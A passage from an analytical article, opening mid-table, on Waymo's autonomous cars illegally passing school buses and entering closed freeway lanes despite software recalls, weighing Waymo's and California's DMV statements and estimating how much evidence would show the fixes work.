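| Fix halved the rate, reporting doubled | 10,000 | 20 | 100% | 20 | 2 |

The most useful missing figure is the number of encounters. Waymo could search its logs for every stopped school bus its cars encountered, before and after the update, and publish the share they passed illegally. The search would need to use the same method for both periods and not rely only on what the car recognised at the time. A car that didn't recognise a closed lane, for example, may not have recorded that it entered one.

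Austin's school bus cameras provide an outside check on reporting. If the same number of cameras covered the same routes throughout, greater public interest couldn't explain a change in the number of recorded passes. But the district would still need to know how often Waymo's cars encountered its buses. The total number of recorded passes rose from 19 to 23 between late November and late January, which may mean the pace slowed, although schools were closed for part of that time.

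Investigators could also sort the later incidents by cause. The November 2025 fix was mainly for cars that stopped for a school bus, or began to stop, and then drove past it because the software judged that they were in the way. If cars are still doing that, the fix didn't cover enough variations. If they are now failing to stop at all, the fix may have worked but left a separate problem. According to the original filing, Waymo's engineers were studying "increased rates" of passing school buses, which suggests that cars sometimes passed them before the August release too, so there may have been more than one problem from the start.

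The freeway failures are stronger evidence of poor generalisation. The June update was supposed to help cars recognise construction zones and give those zones proper priority. Yet on 9 November cars again drove into lanes closed with cones, as they had on 18 May. More freeway driving could explain the number of entries into closed lanes, but not why the cars still made such a similar mistake.

The entries also weren't independent. All 13 counted in the spring happened on three dates, and the last three in the autumn happened on a single date. Because the cars share software, 24 entries may represent far fewer separate failures. The three entries soon after the 6 November update may likewise all have involved one closure that the update didn't handle, so they don't show that it made the cars worse.

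### Waymo's reply and the return to freeways

In a statement quoted by Wilkins, Waymo called the November recalls "standard steps in our rigorous safety approach to validating and refining our technology" and said "the data confirms that we’re making roads safer in the communities we serve". Potter quotes the company as calling the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", while the DMV called the entries into construction zones "recurring".

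The two descriptions can both be true, because an event can be rare per mile and still keep happening. Waymo's overall safety record doesn't settle the disagreement, because its comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. The absence of collisions is reassuring, but 24 entries are too few to show that the risk to construction workers is low. Even if one entry in 100 led to a worker being hit, 24 independent entries would have a 79 per cent chance of including no such crash, and the chance would be higher if the entries were related.

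Hogan expects Waymo to solve these problems "recall by recall", the way human drivers learn from experience. Koopman warns about this approach in his heavy-tail argument, and the June freeway update doesn't seem to have generalized even to similar closures.

Withdrawing from freeways prevents nearly all entries into closed freeway lanes, whatever their cause, even if the software doesn't generalise. Stopping service around school hours would similarly avoid most encounters with school buses, though Waymo would lose many rides. But Waymo can't avoid hand signals this way, because a police officer may have to direct traffic at any intersection.

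California will let Waymo back onto its freeways once the company shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions", according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The article reports that the state's DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. It also reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

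Waymo would need about 3,000 independent encounters with closed lanes, none of which its cars entered, to show with 95 per cent confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. A hundred cars passing the same row of cones in one night would count as little more than one independent encounter.
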